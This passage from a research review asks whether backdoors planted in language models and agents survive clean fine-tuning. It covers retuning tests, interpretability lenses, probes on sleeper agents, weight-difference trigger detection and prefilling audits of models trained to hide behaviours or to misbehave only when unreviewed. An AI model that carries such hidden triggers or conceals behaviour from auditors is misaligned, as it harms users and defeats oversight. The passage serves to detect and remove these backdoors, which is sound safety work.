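where $f$ is the classifier and $L$ is its loss on the correct label $y$. The model must therefore classify images correctly even after a step back towards the backdoor. The training images include some with an approximate trigger, which another method reconstructs from the suspect model.

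After retuning, the average ASR was between about 1% and 7.5%, depending on the dataset and architecture, and accuracy on clean images fell by around two percentage points. Using the reconstructed triggers without the backward step gave less protection against retuning. This comparison supports the distance explanation better than the blended models do, because it changes the training rather than only how the result is examined. It is also further evidence that a defence need not stop at a low ASR, although path-aware minimisation requires more than clean data.

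### Do the image results carry over to text?

Min and colleagues left language models to future work, and their findings may not apply to them. An image classifier outputs a single label, so its payload has no opening or continuation. Their test can show that a classifier quickly relearns a wrong label, but not whether a language model has kept the later tokens of a payload.

The control may also be harder to pass in a language model. A never-backdoored classifier learned little in five passes, but Fu and Gao's never-backdoored base model caught up with their formerly backdoored one after two. A retuning test for text therefore probably needs to record ASR during the first few updates as well as at the end.

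The geometry may also be different for language models. Min and colleagues found that backdoored and cleaned classifiers lay in separate low-error regions, divided by a clear barrier. But they also cite earlier findings that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network tend to share one such region. Language models nearly always start from a pretrained network, and fine-tuning often changes them only slightly. A cleaned language model might therefore lie even closer to the backdoored one, or the straight line between them might be a poor guide to how easily the payload returns.

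### Adding a second backdoor as a defence

Huang and colleagues studied a different kind of further training in agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. They installed a backdoor in Qwen3-8B that caused a harmful action, such as deleting a file or transferring money. Then, playing a defender who knows nothing about this backdoor, they installed a second one with a known trigger to try to displace the first. Half of the defender's examples contained a trigger and a payload, though not the attacker's, so this wasn't clean fine-tuning.

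The study's summary combines figures from two different sets of experiments when it reports that this step erased about 56% of the original backdoors across 115 experiments. The appendix gives these counts.

| Outcome for the original backdoor | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
| Rerouted | 19 |
| Partly preserved | 10 |
| Persistent | 15 |
| Second backdoor failed to install | 15 |

The 56% is a share of the 100 experiments in which the second backdoor worked. As a share of all 115, it would be 49%.

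The category names can also mislead. "Erased" means roughly that the ASR was below 5% and the agent no longer reacted visibly to the trigger. Nobody retrained these agents to see how fast the payload returned, so some of the 56 backdoors may only have been suppressed. The old trigger set off the new action at least half of the time in only eight of the 19 "rerouted" cases. In the others, the agent mostly continued to announce that it had noticed the trigger. The team also found some rerouting among the backdoors it had counted as erased.

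Each backdoored agent first wrote a set phrase saying that it had detected the trigger, and then acted. In the rerouted cases, the phrase usually survived but the original action disappeared. This is the opposite of blocking a payload's opening and leaving the rest intact. The second backdoor often taught the agent the same phrase, which may have helped preserve it. Even so, the result shows that further training can remove a later part of a payload and leave its beginning in place.

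The only simple feature that predicted whether a backdoor would survive was whether both triggers were of the same type, such as two languages or two places. When they were, the original action never persisted. Durability also depended on how the attacker had written the training examples. Huang and colleagues took five of the most persistent backdoors and installed them again using examples from a different model. All five again worked every time when first installed, but the second backdoor now erased four of them. Perfect performance at installation is therefore a poor predictor of how well a backdoor will last.

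Original backdoors were harder to remove when two to four were installed together, and 28 of 78 (36%) were erased. In a last step, the defender trained the agent to behave normally when it saw the defender's own trigger. This brought the original backdoor's ASR below 5% in 35 of 40 runs, though that sample contained relatively few of the most persistent backdoors, and some internal traces remained. The study didn't compare these steps with an equal amount of ordinary training, so it can't show how much of the erasure came from the defender's backdoor.

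### What an ASR of zero can hide

Part of the problem is sampling. If none of 100 triggered prompts produces the payload, the true rate could still be as high as 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. More prompts would narrow this range, but some tests would miss a strong remnant of the backdoor no matter how many prompts they used.

Zhan and colleagues, for example, had the model choose the most probable token at every step, a common way to make results repeatable. Suppose that after clean fine-tuning, the trigger gives the payload's first token a probability of 45% and an ordinary token 55%. The model picks the ordinary token every time, so the ASR is zero. In a model that was never backdoored, the payload's first token might have a probability of one in a million, and the ASR would also be zero. A small change to the weights could raise the token's probability above 50% in the first model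 and bring the payload back on every triggered prompt, while the second model would need far more training to produce it.

In *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (2024), attackers concealed backdoors in image classifiers so well that the ASR was only 0.07% to 0.60%. Later fine-tuning raised it to 93% to 97% for the simplest kind of trigger. Measuring only the ASR before that fine-tuning would have missed the backdoor in every one of these models.

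A backdoored model may match the right control after clean fine-tuning and still retain the backdoor. After training on BooksCorpus, the backdoored GPT-Neo had the same 6% ASR as the original model. This could happen if training erased the backdoor, or if it only made the payload slightly less likely than another output. Kandpal and colleagues did not retrain the two models to see which would learn the backdoor faster.

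## Where in the network does a suppressed payload remain?

If clean fine-tuning leaves part of a backdoor in place, activity inside the cleaned model may reveal it even when the outputs don't. Researchers have looked for backdoors in models' activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) and in their weights. Nearly all of this work examines backdoors that still function, so it is better evidence of where a working backdoor is than of what remains after cleaning.

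### Reading a layer as a prediction

At each token position, a transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds to it. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which gives a score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

The logit lens applies this last step early. For the residual stream $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$, it computes

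$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big),$$

where norm is the model's final rescaling. The result is a next-token prediction, as if the model had stopped at layer $\ell$. In many models these predictions start as noise or rough guesses and gradually approach the actual output.

The logit lens assumes that a middle layer stores a concept along the same direction as the last layer does. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, point out that nothing in the architecture requires this, and that the method fails entirely on some models. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrects for what the remaining layers do. It measures how a small change to $h_\ell$ at position $t$ would change the final-layer vector at that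 position and every later one, then averages over positions and a thousand ordinary prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The logit lens is the special case of the Jacobian lens in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix. Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, and $W_U$ takes the score for "yes" from the first and the score for "no" from the second. If a middle layer holds (3, 1), the logit lens gives "yes" the higher score. If the remaining layers swap the two numbers on average, $J_\ell$ turns (3, 1) into (1, 3), and the Jacobian lens gives "no" the higher score.

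Because the Jacobian lens's average includes later positions, a high-scoring token may be one the model is disposed to write several words later rather than next. Gurnee and colleagues found that the readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, so the lens could easily miss a remnant of the payload there.

### The lens on a backdoored agent

In August 2026, Huang and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to find the trigger traces described in the first section. They read the model's activity at the position just before the visible reply, where it determines the reply's first token. The backdoor in their example made the agent announce that it had detected the trigger and then transfer money.

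| Model | Input | Lens reading before the first reply token | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | With trigger | Trigger-related tokens dominate layers 24 to 35 | Announcement and transfer |
| Backdoored | Without trigger | Trigger-related tokens stay prominent until the final layer | Ordinary |
| After installing and training away a second backdoor | With original trigger | Ordinary tokens dominate through the final layers, but trigger-related tokens remain in the top ten | Ordinary |

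The second row makes the third harder to interpret, because trigger-related tokens stayed prominent in the backdoored model almost to the end even without the trigger. Their presence therefore doesn't show that the model has detected a trigger or is about to produce the payload. The traces in the cleaned model could be a weak remnant of a general tendency to write the announcement.

The way the team fitted the lens may also have favoured these tokens. They averaged over 64 to 160 examples from the backdoor and decontamination data, half poisoned and half benign, instead of a thousand ordinary prompts. The announcement is a common continuation in such data. Applying the same lens to a control model that was never backdoored would help to show how much of the trace comes from the backdoor. The comparison is also a visualisation of selected cases, with one prompt for each condition and no count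 of how often the pattern occurs.

A second internal comparison was inconclusive. For eight pairs of backdoors, Huang and colleagues compared the 50,000 weights that changed most when they installed each backdoor. Between 0.2% and 9.4% of these weights were the same for both backdoors in a pair. The most affected neurons overlapped much more, by 66% to 80%. On both measures, the overlap in the two pairs where the original backdoor persisted fell within the range for the three where it was erased.

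### Recognising a trigger and acting on it

Huang and colleagues scored the announcement and the harmful action separately. The recognition rate is the share of triggered prompts that produce the announcement, whether or not the action follows. To train away the second, defensive backdoor, they used two kinds of examples. In some runs, the agent in the examples ignored the trigger and did the user's task. In others, it acknowledged the trigger, declined the harmful action and then did the task.

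After being trained to acknowledge and decline, all three models tested still recognised the defensive backdoor's trigger 100% of the time but almost never took the harmful action. Across both kinds of training, the rate of harmful action was 0% in 37 of 40 runs and 1% to 2% in the other three.

A model can therefore recognise a trigger without acting on it. But the training examples here contained the announcement, so recognition didn't survive on its own. The rerouted backdoors from the previous section are better evidence that recognition can occur without action when the training data has no such examples.

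Preserving trigger recognition might also help other backdoors survive. The original backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) fell below 5% in 21 of the 22 runs that taught the agent to ignore the defensive trigger, but in only 14 of the 18 that taught it to acknowledge it and decline. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance.

Recognition and action are parts of the agent's text in these experiments, and the scores don't show which layers produce them. Researchers can look for those layers with activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) used patching on working backdoors with language triggers, but didn't test cleaned ones. Information about the trigger usually gathered at the trigger's last token, within the early layers. The exception was a German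 trigger in a model with one billion parameters, where the information first appeared at an earlier token and moved to the last one around layer 12. These tokens are all in the prompt, so the model gathers this information before the reply begins.

### Probes on sleeper agents

A linear probe classifies an activation by a weighted sum of its numbers, $w \cdot h_\ell(x)$. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic used such probes to predict whether a sleeper agent was about to produce its payload. They derived the weights $w$ from generic pairs of statements that contained no information about the trigger or the payload, such as "yes" and "no" answers to whether the model was doing something dangerous. The probes had a ROC-AUC above 0.99 and worked across several base models, triggers and training methods.

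The probe reads the last token of the input, so the information it uses is present before the model begins its reply. A change that only made the payload's first token less probable might therefore leave the probe's signal intact. However, the published scores come from models that still produced their payloads. ROC-AUC needs examples of both outcomes, so it could not be computed for a fully suppressed backdoor. In a cleaned model, researchers could instead test whether the probe still separates triggered prompts from ordinary ones.

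*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* found a related signal in the middle and late layers of the 32-layer SmolLM2-360M. The study subtracted the base model's activations from the backdoored model's on the same text. It then trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences to break them into many features, few of which are active at once. At layer 18, the best feature was active only on inputs with the trigger, but on just 25% of them. This was the highest share possible, because the scoring counted a feature as active only on its top 5% of samples, and a fifth of the samples contained the trigger. This experiment also involved no cleaning.

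### Triggers and payloads in weight differences

If the base model is available, an auditor can subtract its weights from the suspect model's. Petrowitsch and colleagues did this for the matrices that write to the residual stream, and split each difference into simple components:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \Delta W\, m = \sum_i \sigma_i\, (v_i^{\top} m)\, u_i .$$

Here $m$ is the layer's internal activity. Each $v_i$ is a pattern of activity that sets off part of the change, $u_i$ is the direction that the layer adds to the residual stream in response, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength. The team decoded each $u_i$ into tokens with a lens. They tested five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, some trained in more than one way. With a refined Jacobian lens, a word related to the payload was among the top ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. Such words ranked poorly in the first eight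 of the model's 32 layers.

To find triggers, the team examined the matrices that read from the residual stream in those first eight layers. A trigger word ranked first or second in the vocabulary for three of the five backdoors, and payload words ranked first for the other two. But for those three backdoors, the trigger also ranked highly in control models trained on the same prompts with normal answers. Words can therefore rank highly because a model learned to read them, even if they activate nothing. Payload words did not rank highly in the controls, except for the compliance backdoor, whose target words were those of a refusal.

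Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, scored each token $k$ by how strongly the weight changes in early layers act on it:

$$\sigma_\ell(k) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}_\ell|} \sum_{M \in \mathcal{M}_\ell} \big\lVert \Delta W_\ell^{M}\, x_\ell[k] \big\rVert .$$

$\mathcal{M}_\ell$ is a set of matrices that read from the residual stream, and $x_\ell[k]$ is the typical input that token $k$ gives them in the base model. The raw scores are almost useless because scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model have a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compared each token's score with its usual range in clean fine-tunes. With this adjustment, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test.

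To test causation, Khilar restored the base value of every weight the method had examined, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The method covers only some of the matrices in alternate layers, so the remaining weights were apparently enough to sustain the backdoor. By resetting more weights, Khilar traced the behaviour to roughly the first eight layers, but no block of four layers was necessary for it. In three models, the backdoor stopped working only after Khilar reset the first 7, 9 and 15 layers, respectively.

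The closest thing in this work to a test after cleaning is one of Khilar's models, a Qwen2.5-0.5B in which further training on clean data happened to destroy the backdoor. The trigger still ranked first, and Khilar concludes that the trace remained after the mechanism was gone. But that training had updated only a block of early layers, so it isn't surprising that a trace survived in the others. The only evidence that the mechanism was gone is a low attack success rate.

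### How layer depth relates to token depth

The formula for $\Delta W\,m$ also describes how clean fine-tuning could block only a payload's opening. Suppose fine-tuning changes one matrix in the last layer, and the pattern $v$ matches activity that occurs only at the start of a reply. The change could then lower the score of the payload's first token at that position and do almost nothing elsewhere. If the trigger had given this token a probability of 98%, lowering its log-odds by 6 would cut the probability to about 11%, so the reply would usually begin with a different token.

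The earlier layers would process the trigger as before, and later positions in the reply could still use the results through attention. The last layer's output at one position affects later positions only through the token chosen there, because no layer comes after it. If a tester supplied the payload's first token, this particular change would therefore not affect the rest of the payload.

However, a change that is shallow in layers need not be shallow in tokens, or vice versa. All positions share the same weights, so a change to the last layer could respond to activity throughout the reply and make one of the payload's words improbable wherever it might occur. A change to an early layer could respond only to activity at the start of the reply and block only the opening.

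The readings from Huang and colleagues only partly fit a late change. On prompts without the trigger, their backdoored model switched to an ordinary reply as late as the final layer. In the cleaned model, ordinary tokens already dominated before that layer, so the training had probably changed more than the last step. That training also used examples with a trigger, which clean fine-tuning lacks. A reading at the first reply token can't show what the cleaned model would do 20 tokens into the payload.

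### Is the remaining trace still in use?

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, notes that lenses and probes mainly show what can be decoded from an activation, not whether the model uses it. The two can differ even in a tiny model. In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) trained three-layer models in which a trigger word switched the output from positive to negative words. The logit lens showed only the feed-forward blocks in the first and third layers pushing the output strongly towards negative words. But replacing any one block's output with its average, including the second layer's, made the negative words disappear, so the second block was necessary to the backdoor even though the lens gave little sign of it.

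This kind of intervention, called ablation, can also test a trace that the lens does reveal. If $\hat{v}$ is a vector of length one along the trace's direction, the tester replaces each activation $h$ with

$$h' = h - (\hat{v}^{\top} h)\,\hat{v}$$

and lets the model continue. Gurnee and colleagues used ablation to test representations that they had found with the Jacobian lens. They had trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted, which improved its behaviour even without interruptions. Ablating the representations that this training had added largely reversed the improvement, so the model was using them.

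A cleaned model doesn't produce the payload before or after the ablation, so testers need a more sensitive measure. They could record the probability of the whole payload given the trigger, or of its later tokens given the trigger and the payload's opening. If that probability starts higher than in a control model that was never backdoored, and ablating the trace lowers it to the control's level, the model still uses the trace. Ablating a random direction of similar strength should have much less effect.

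Patching between models could show where the suppression acts. A tester would run the cleaned model on a triggered prompt, copy its residual stream at layer $\ell$ and every position into the original backdoored model, and run that model's remaining layers. If the payload appears, the cleaned model's first $\ell$ layers still compute the information needed to produce it, and the suppression acts in later layers. Activations from a control model that was never backdoored should not produce the payload in the same test. Copying the backdoored model's activations into the cleaned model would test whether the cleaned model's later layers can still produce the payload.

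A negative result would be harder to interpret, because copied activations can disrupt a model for unrelated reasons. When Lamparth and Reuel patched activations within their small models, nearly all the negative output disappeared whichever block they patched, so they could not tell which blocks mattered.

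## Does a suppressed payload return when its opening is supplied?

A tester who knows a backdoor's payload can look for it in a cleaned model, without examining the model's internals, by supplying the payload's first few tokens and checking whether the model writes the rest more often than a never-backdoored control does. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run this test on a language model after clean fine-tuning. The closest is a 2025 experiment that measured how probable a payload's tokens were after cleaning, and its result counts against the payload returning. Other evidence comes from audits in which researchers prefilled the responses of models trained to hide facts or behaviours.

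### What clean data trains directly

The arguments on both sides depend on how fine-tuning changes a model's predictions. Let $c$ be a context (the prompt and the reply so far) and $y$ the next token in the training data. The loss at that position is $L = -\log \pi(y \mid c)$, and its derivative with respect to the score $z_v$ of any token $v$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v} = \pi(v \mid c) - \mathbf{1}[v = y],$$

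where $\mathbf{1}[v = y]$ is 1 if $v$ is the token in the data and 0 otherwise. Training therefore raises the score of the token in the data and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability.

If a suppressed payload is an unusual string, it might return when its opening is supplied, because clean replies practically never begin that way. The loss then doesn't cover what the model predicts after the opening, so training puts little direct pressure on the rest of the payload. Fine-tuning might break only the link between the trigger and the first token. Shen and colleagues' work on BAIT suggests that the later tokens of a fixed string barely depend on the trigger, so they could remain after that link is broken.

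Supplying the opening may not bring the payload back, because clean fine-tuning hardly pushes directly against any of the payload's tokens, including the opening. Suppose the payload's first token has a probability of 98% with the trigger and one in a million without it. The push against a token is proportional to its probability, and clean prompts never contain the trigger, so the push here is tiny. In the first section's invented example of safety training, the agreeable opening started with a probability of 0.5, so the push against it would be 500,000 times as strong. Clean fine-tuning therefore affects the payload mainly through shared weights, and those changes may alter later tokens as much as early ones.

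The formula also suggests that a payload is more likely to return if clean replies rarely open the same way. One of Shen and colleagues' payloads began with "We", and the correct second word followed with an average probability of 0.68. Some clean replies also begin with "We" but continue differently. Each of these would strongly and directly push down the payload's second word, with a weight of about 0.68. The same applies to insecure code if its first token also begins safe code in the clean data.

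### A payload's token probabilities after cleaning

In *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025), Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues trained Gemini Nano, a 1.8-billion-parameter Google model, to answer one particular coding request with a program containing a fixed random key. This pair made up a fifth of the 1,000 training examples. After the team fine-tuned the backdoored models on benign coding data, none of them reproduced any part of the key.

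The more useful measurement is the perplexity of the whole payload when the trigger is in the prompt. For a payload of $N$ tokens, perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi(a_i \mid x, a_{<i})\right).$$

Perplexity is 1 if the model is certain of every token, and 1,000 if the tokens have a typical probability of one in a thousand. It conventionally scores each token given the correct earlier tokens, much as if a tester supplied every prefix in turn and checked the next token. The table gives the results for a 100-character key. The rank determines the size of the adapter the team trained.

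| Adapter rank | Key characters reproduced before cleaning | Perplexity before cleaning | Perplexity after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 9.52 | 780 |
| 8 | 32 | 1.51 | 883 |
| 16 | 47 | 1.03 | 1,350 |
| 32 | 100 | 1.04 | 1,240 |
| 64 | 100 | 1.04 | 1,090 |

Supplying the opening would probably not have brought the payload back. For perplexity to reach 1,090, cleaning must have made tokens improbable far into the payload, even with the correct text before them. Suppressing only the opening would have raised perplexity much less. If cleaning had cut each of the first ten tokens of a 150-token payload to a probability of one in a million and left the other 140 as they were at rank 64, the perplexity would be only about 2.6.

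The experiment had no never-backdoored control, but one failed backdoor is a rough substitute. A rank-16 model never learned its 16-character key and had a perplexity of 538 before cleaning and 1,030 afterwards. The successfully backdoored models ended up in about the same range, which is consistent with erasure. These values are puzzlingly high, because much of the payload is ordinary Python, which a working coding model should predict well. They may partly reflect something other than forgetting the key, and scoring the key and the surrounding code separately would help determine whether they do.

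Lin and colleagues also cleaned thoroughly, running up to 100 passes over the data and keeping the checkpoint with the best evaluation loss. Fine-tuning for two or three passes might change the later tokens much less. They note that their payload was unlike the benign data, whereas the payloads in *Sleeper Agents* were closer to the safety data that failed to remove them. If that explains the different results, it weakens the argument that suppressed payloads return, because that argument implies unusual payloads should survive best.

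### A worked example

Prefilling could distinguish two cleaned models that look the same in ordinary tests. In an invented example, the payload has four tokens, and both models give the first a probability of 0.001. Model A gives each later token a probability of 0.95, and Model B gives each 0.05. The probability of the whole payload is

$$0.001 \times 0.95^3 \approx 0.00086 \quad \text{for A}, \qquad 0.001 \times 0.05^3 \approx 0.0000001 \quad \text{for B}.$$

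A tester would expect less than one payload from either model in a thousand triggered prompts. If the tester supplies the first token, Model A completes the payload with probability $0.95^3 \approx 0.857$, and Model B with probability $0.05^3 = 0.000125$.

The 0.857 probability still has to be compared with that of a never-backdoored control. If the control also gave the first token a probability of 0.001 and each later token 0.6, it would complete the payload with probability 0.216 when given the first token. Only the excess of 0.641 would then be evidence that Model A retained anything.

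| Payload tokens supplied | Model A | Model B | Control | Excess of Model A over control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00086 | 0.0000001 | 0.00022 | 0.00064 |
| 1 | 0.857 | 0.000125 | 0.216 | 0.641 |
| 2 | 0.903 | 0.0025 | 0.360 | 0.543 |
| 3 | 0.950 | 0.05 | 0.600 | 0.350 |

Model A's excess over the control is largest with one token supplied and then shrinks, because a longer prefix makes the payload easier for the control to complete. Model A finishes the payload 95% of the time when given three of the four tokens, but this is weaker evidence that it kept the payload than the 86% after one token. A random string is a better payload here than a familiar phrase, since the control would almost never complete it. Model B scores below the control at every prefix length, so prefilling gives no sign that it kept the payload.

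A small sample is enough to detect an excess this large. With 100 prompts per model, the 95% margin of error on the 0.641 would be about 0.11.

### The comparison a direct test would need

Let $S_M(k, T)$ be the probability that model $M$ completes the payload after the tester supplies its first $k$ tokens, where $T$ is 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The quantity of interest is

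$$E_T(k) = S_{\text{cleaned}}(k, T) - S_{\text{control}}(k, T).$$

The tester measures $E_T(k)$ at several prefix lengths, with and without the trigger. The main patterns would have different explanations.

| Pattern | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Similar excess with and without the trigger | The later tokens still follow from the earlier ones, and the trigger adds little |
| Excess only with the trigger | The model still detects the trigger, which still affects the later tokens |
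| Excess only after a longer prefix | Cleaning changed several early tokens but left the later ones largely intact |
| No excess at any length | Prefilling gives no evidence of suppression |

The comparison should also include the original backdoored model. If that model can't complete the payload from a prefix without the trigger, a cleaned model's failure to do so can't be attributed to cleaning. In a related test, *Simulate and Eliminate* (2024) measured the probability of the payload's first token and of the whole phrase in a backdoored Llama 2, with and without the trigger. It found a strong link between trigger and payload, but measured this before removing the backdoor.

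Even an intact backdoor rarely produces its payload when given neither the trigger nor a prefix. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) tested 75 backdoored models on 1,000 prompts each without the trigger. Of these, 59 models never produced the payload, and the other 16 produced it at most five times each. The prompts without the trigger must also contain no part of it, because Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half of the time in a Gemma model with 270 million parameters.

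Researchers who install a backdoor know its payload, but a model's owner usually doesn't and would have to search for it, as BAIT does. Leaked training data could also help. When Bullwinkel and colleagues gave intact backdoored models only the formatting tokens that precede a user's message, the models often reproduced entire poisoned examples, including the payload. Twelve Phi-4-mini models produced a wider variety of poisoned examples than of clean ones. The study covered detection but not removal, so it is unknown whether a cleaned model would still leak its payload this way.

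### Why compliance payloads mislead

Prefilling is least informative when the payload is compliance with harmful requests, because it can draw harmful answers from models that never had a backdoor, as Struppek and colleagues found with ordinary open-weight models. Suppose a cleaned model gives harmful answers to 60% of prefilled requests and the control to 57%. Only the three-point difference could be evidence that a backdoor has returned, and a tester would need about 4,200 requests per model to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. The control also needs to have had the clean training, because ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals by itself.

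In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) encountered the same problem when they searched for triggers. They built roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and trained matched controls on the same data without the poisoned examples. They then ran an automated search for short texts that make an agreeable opening more probable. The search found general jailbreaks but never the planted trigger, which it might have found if the trigger were the easiest way to get that opening.

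A second search also tried to weaken the model's internal refusal signal. According to Hughes and colleagues' companion post, this produced more effective jailbreaks but still recovered 0% of triggers. A scan recovered the trigger 42% of the time by measuring how strongly each candidate disrupted the link between refusal and the weights behind it. An agreeable opening is therefore too general a search target to identify a compliance backdoor, even when the backdoor is fully active.

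Hughes and colleagues also tried about 24,000 random tokens plus the planted trigger and ranked them by attack success rate (ASR). The trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor. Including the trigger made the test easier, but some triggers still didn't stand out. In Llama-3.1-8B with a compliance backdoor, half of the other candidates reached an ASR of at least 53%. In Qwen3-4B, the compliance trigger ranked 345th.

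The companion post reports that backdoored models were much easier to jailbreak in general, which further complicates prefilling tests. If some of that weakness outlasts clean fine-tuning, a cleaned model could produce the payload more often than the control after an agreeable opening, even if the trigger no longer had any effect. A difference that appears only when the trigger is in the prompt would be better evidence that the backdoor itself survived.

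### Prefilling in audits of hidden facts

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One gave advice that suited the user's gender, another followed an encoded instruction in its prompt, and the third gave hints about a secret word without writing it. The team started each model's reply with words that introduced the secret, then had a smaller model guess it from the continuation.

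Methods based on prefilling succeeded more than 90% of the time with the gender and the encoded instruction. But guessing would give the right gender half the time, and the original model could already decode some of the instructions.

Prefilling was much less effective with the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues attribute this to their training, which strongly suppressed the word itself. The model still had the information, because prefilling worked notably better when they asked for the word in another language or added noise to the model's activations. Clean fine-tuning could have a similar effect if it made the payload's own tokens improbable. Supplying the opening would then fail to bring the payload back, even though much of what produced it remained.

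Censorship is a less artificial example. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, asked two Qwen3 models 90 politically sensitive questions. The models often gave false answers but sometimes gave true ones, so they had at least some of the knowledge. Both models gave more correct facts when the reply started with a supplied rephrasing of the question. The rephrasing contained no answer, so the facts came from the models.

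Despite the gains, no method eliminated false answers, and prefilling the reply increased them in one model. Supplying the start of the user's next message made answers less honest than they were with no intervention.

Casademunt and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a model on an ordinary chat dataset made its answers more truthful, possibly by undoing some of its censorship training. Fine-tuning on the same questions with answers from a DeepSeek model made the model less truthful. Benign data can therefore expose what earlier training suppressed, which may also be why the payload in one of Cui and colleagues' models partly returned during a second round of clean fine-tuning.

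### Prefilling in audits of hidden behaviours

Prefilling has been less successful when the auditor had to find out what a model was hiding. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or inventing citations. An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. When the agent could also prefill, or use either of two similar sampling tools, it succeeded in 34.5% to 35.0% of runs.

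Part of the problem was that the agent often supplied words that the model would probably have written anyway. When a second AI model generated a varied set of prefills, success rose to 51.6%. In one group of models that were hiding scepticism about AI regulation, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs with these prefills, but in only one of 16 with ordinary chat.

The improvement depended on how the models had learned to hide their behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues trained all of them not to confess, using prompts and prefills that had previously drawn confessions. For models that learned the behaviour from example conversations and then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. A cleaned backdoor may be easier to expose, because clean fine-tuning includes no training against prefills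 and because the tester in a controlled experiment already knows the payload, whereas the agent had to discover the hidden behaviour.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They trained five versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the replies. Each misbehaved in a different way, such as by omitting a safety warning or agreeing with a flawed argument. For each one, they trained a control on the same user requests with good replies throughout. They then used five prefills and five plain-text prompts per behaviour, and sampled 100 continuations of each from the backdoored model and its control.

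When prefilled, the backdoored models and their controls revealed the behaviours at indistinguishable rates. Without the controls, some of the replies could have been mistaken for confessions. The backdoors were fully intact, so finding no difference by prefilling doesn't establish that a backdoor is gone.

The prefills in this experiment, however, started a sentence in which the model would explain why it misbehaved, not the payload itself. The judge counted replies that acknowledged, described or explained the pattern. A model may be unable to describe a behaviour that it would readily carry out, so the result is weak evidence of what would have happened if Kane and colleagues had prefilled the opening of the payload, such as the start of a reply that left out the warning.

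A small amount of retraining did distinguish the backdoored models from their controls. Kane and colleagues trained each model for 100 steps on 450 examples of the hidden behaviour, updating a random 5% of the trainable weights. The backdoored model showed the behaviour more strongly than its control in all five pairs. Updating too many weights removed the difference, because the control could then learn the behaviour from scratch. The method resembles Min and colleagues' retuning test, and the results suggest that retraining can reveal a backdoor that a poorly chosen prefill misses.

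The position of the supplied text also matters. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, gave GPT-4.1 a hidden objective in its system prompt and told it to keep this secret. Inserting an admission as one of the model's earlier messages recovered none of the details on any of four tasks. After the model was fine-tuned on examples of admitting factual mistakes, the same questions recovered between 28% and 100%. The inserted message left the model free to choose the opening of its next reply, and Zhang and colleagues found with Claude Sonnet 4 that a new turn can be enough to restore a refusal. The objective was also in the prompt, not the weights, so the experiment tests disclosure more than what training leaves behind.

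### Can models detect inserted text?

A model might also abandon a payload because the supplied opening conflicts with how it would normally reply. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, 2026) studied such conflicts using harmless choices, such as whether a model prefers indie or blockbuster games. They kept only the questions that a model answered consistently across seven rephrasings. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice into the model's reasoning, its reply or an earlier message.

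Detecting an insertion and resisting it were largely separate. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of the opposing insertions, depending on where they were, and never flagged its own text as inserted. Under stronger questioning, it identified 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. When text was inserted at the start of the reply, it recognised the tampering but still followed the inserted text in 28% of cases. In another 12%, it returned to its usual preference without identifying the insertion.

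Resistance is the greater concern for a backdoor test because it can stop a payload whether or not the model identifies the prefix as foreign. In every model Wang and colleagues tested, resistance was much more likely when the inserted text opposed the model's usual choice than when it agreed. A payload's opening will often not fit the reply the prompt calls for, so a capable model may drop it even if the rest of the payload is intact.

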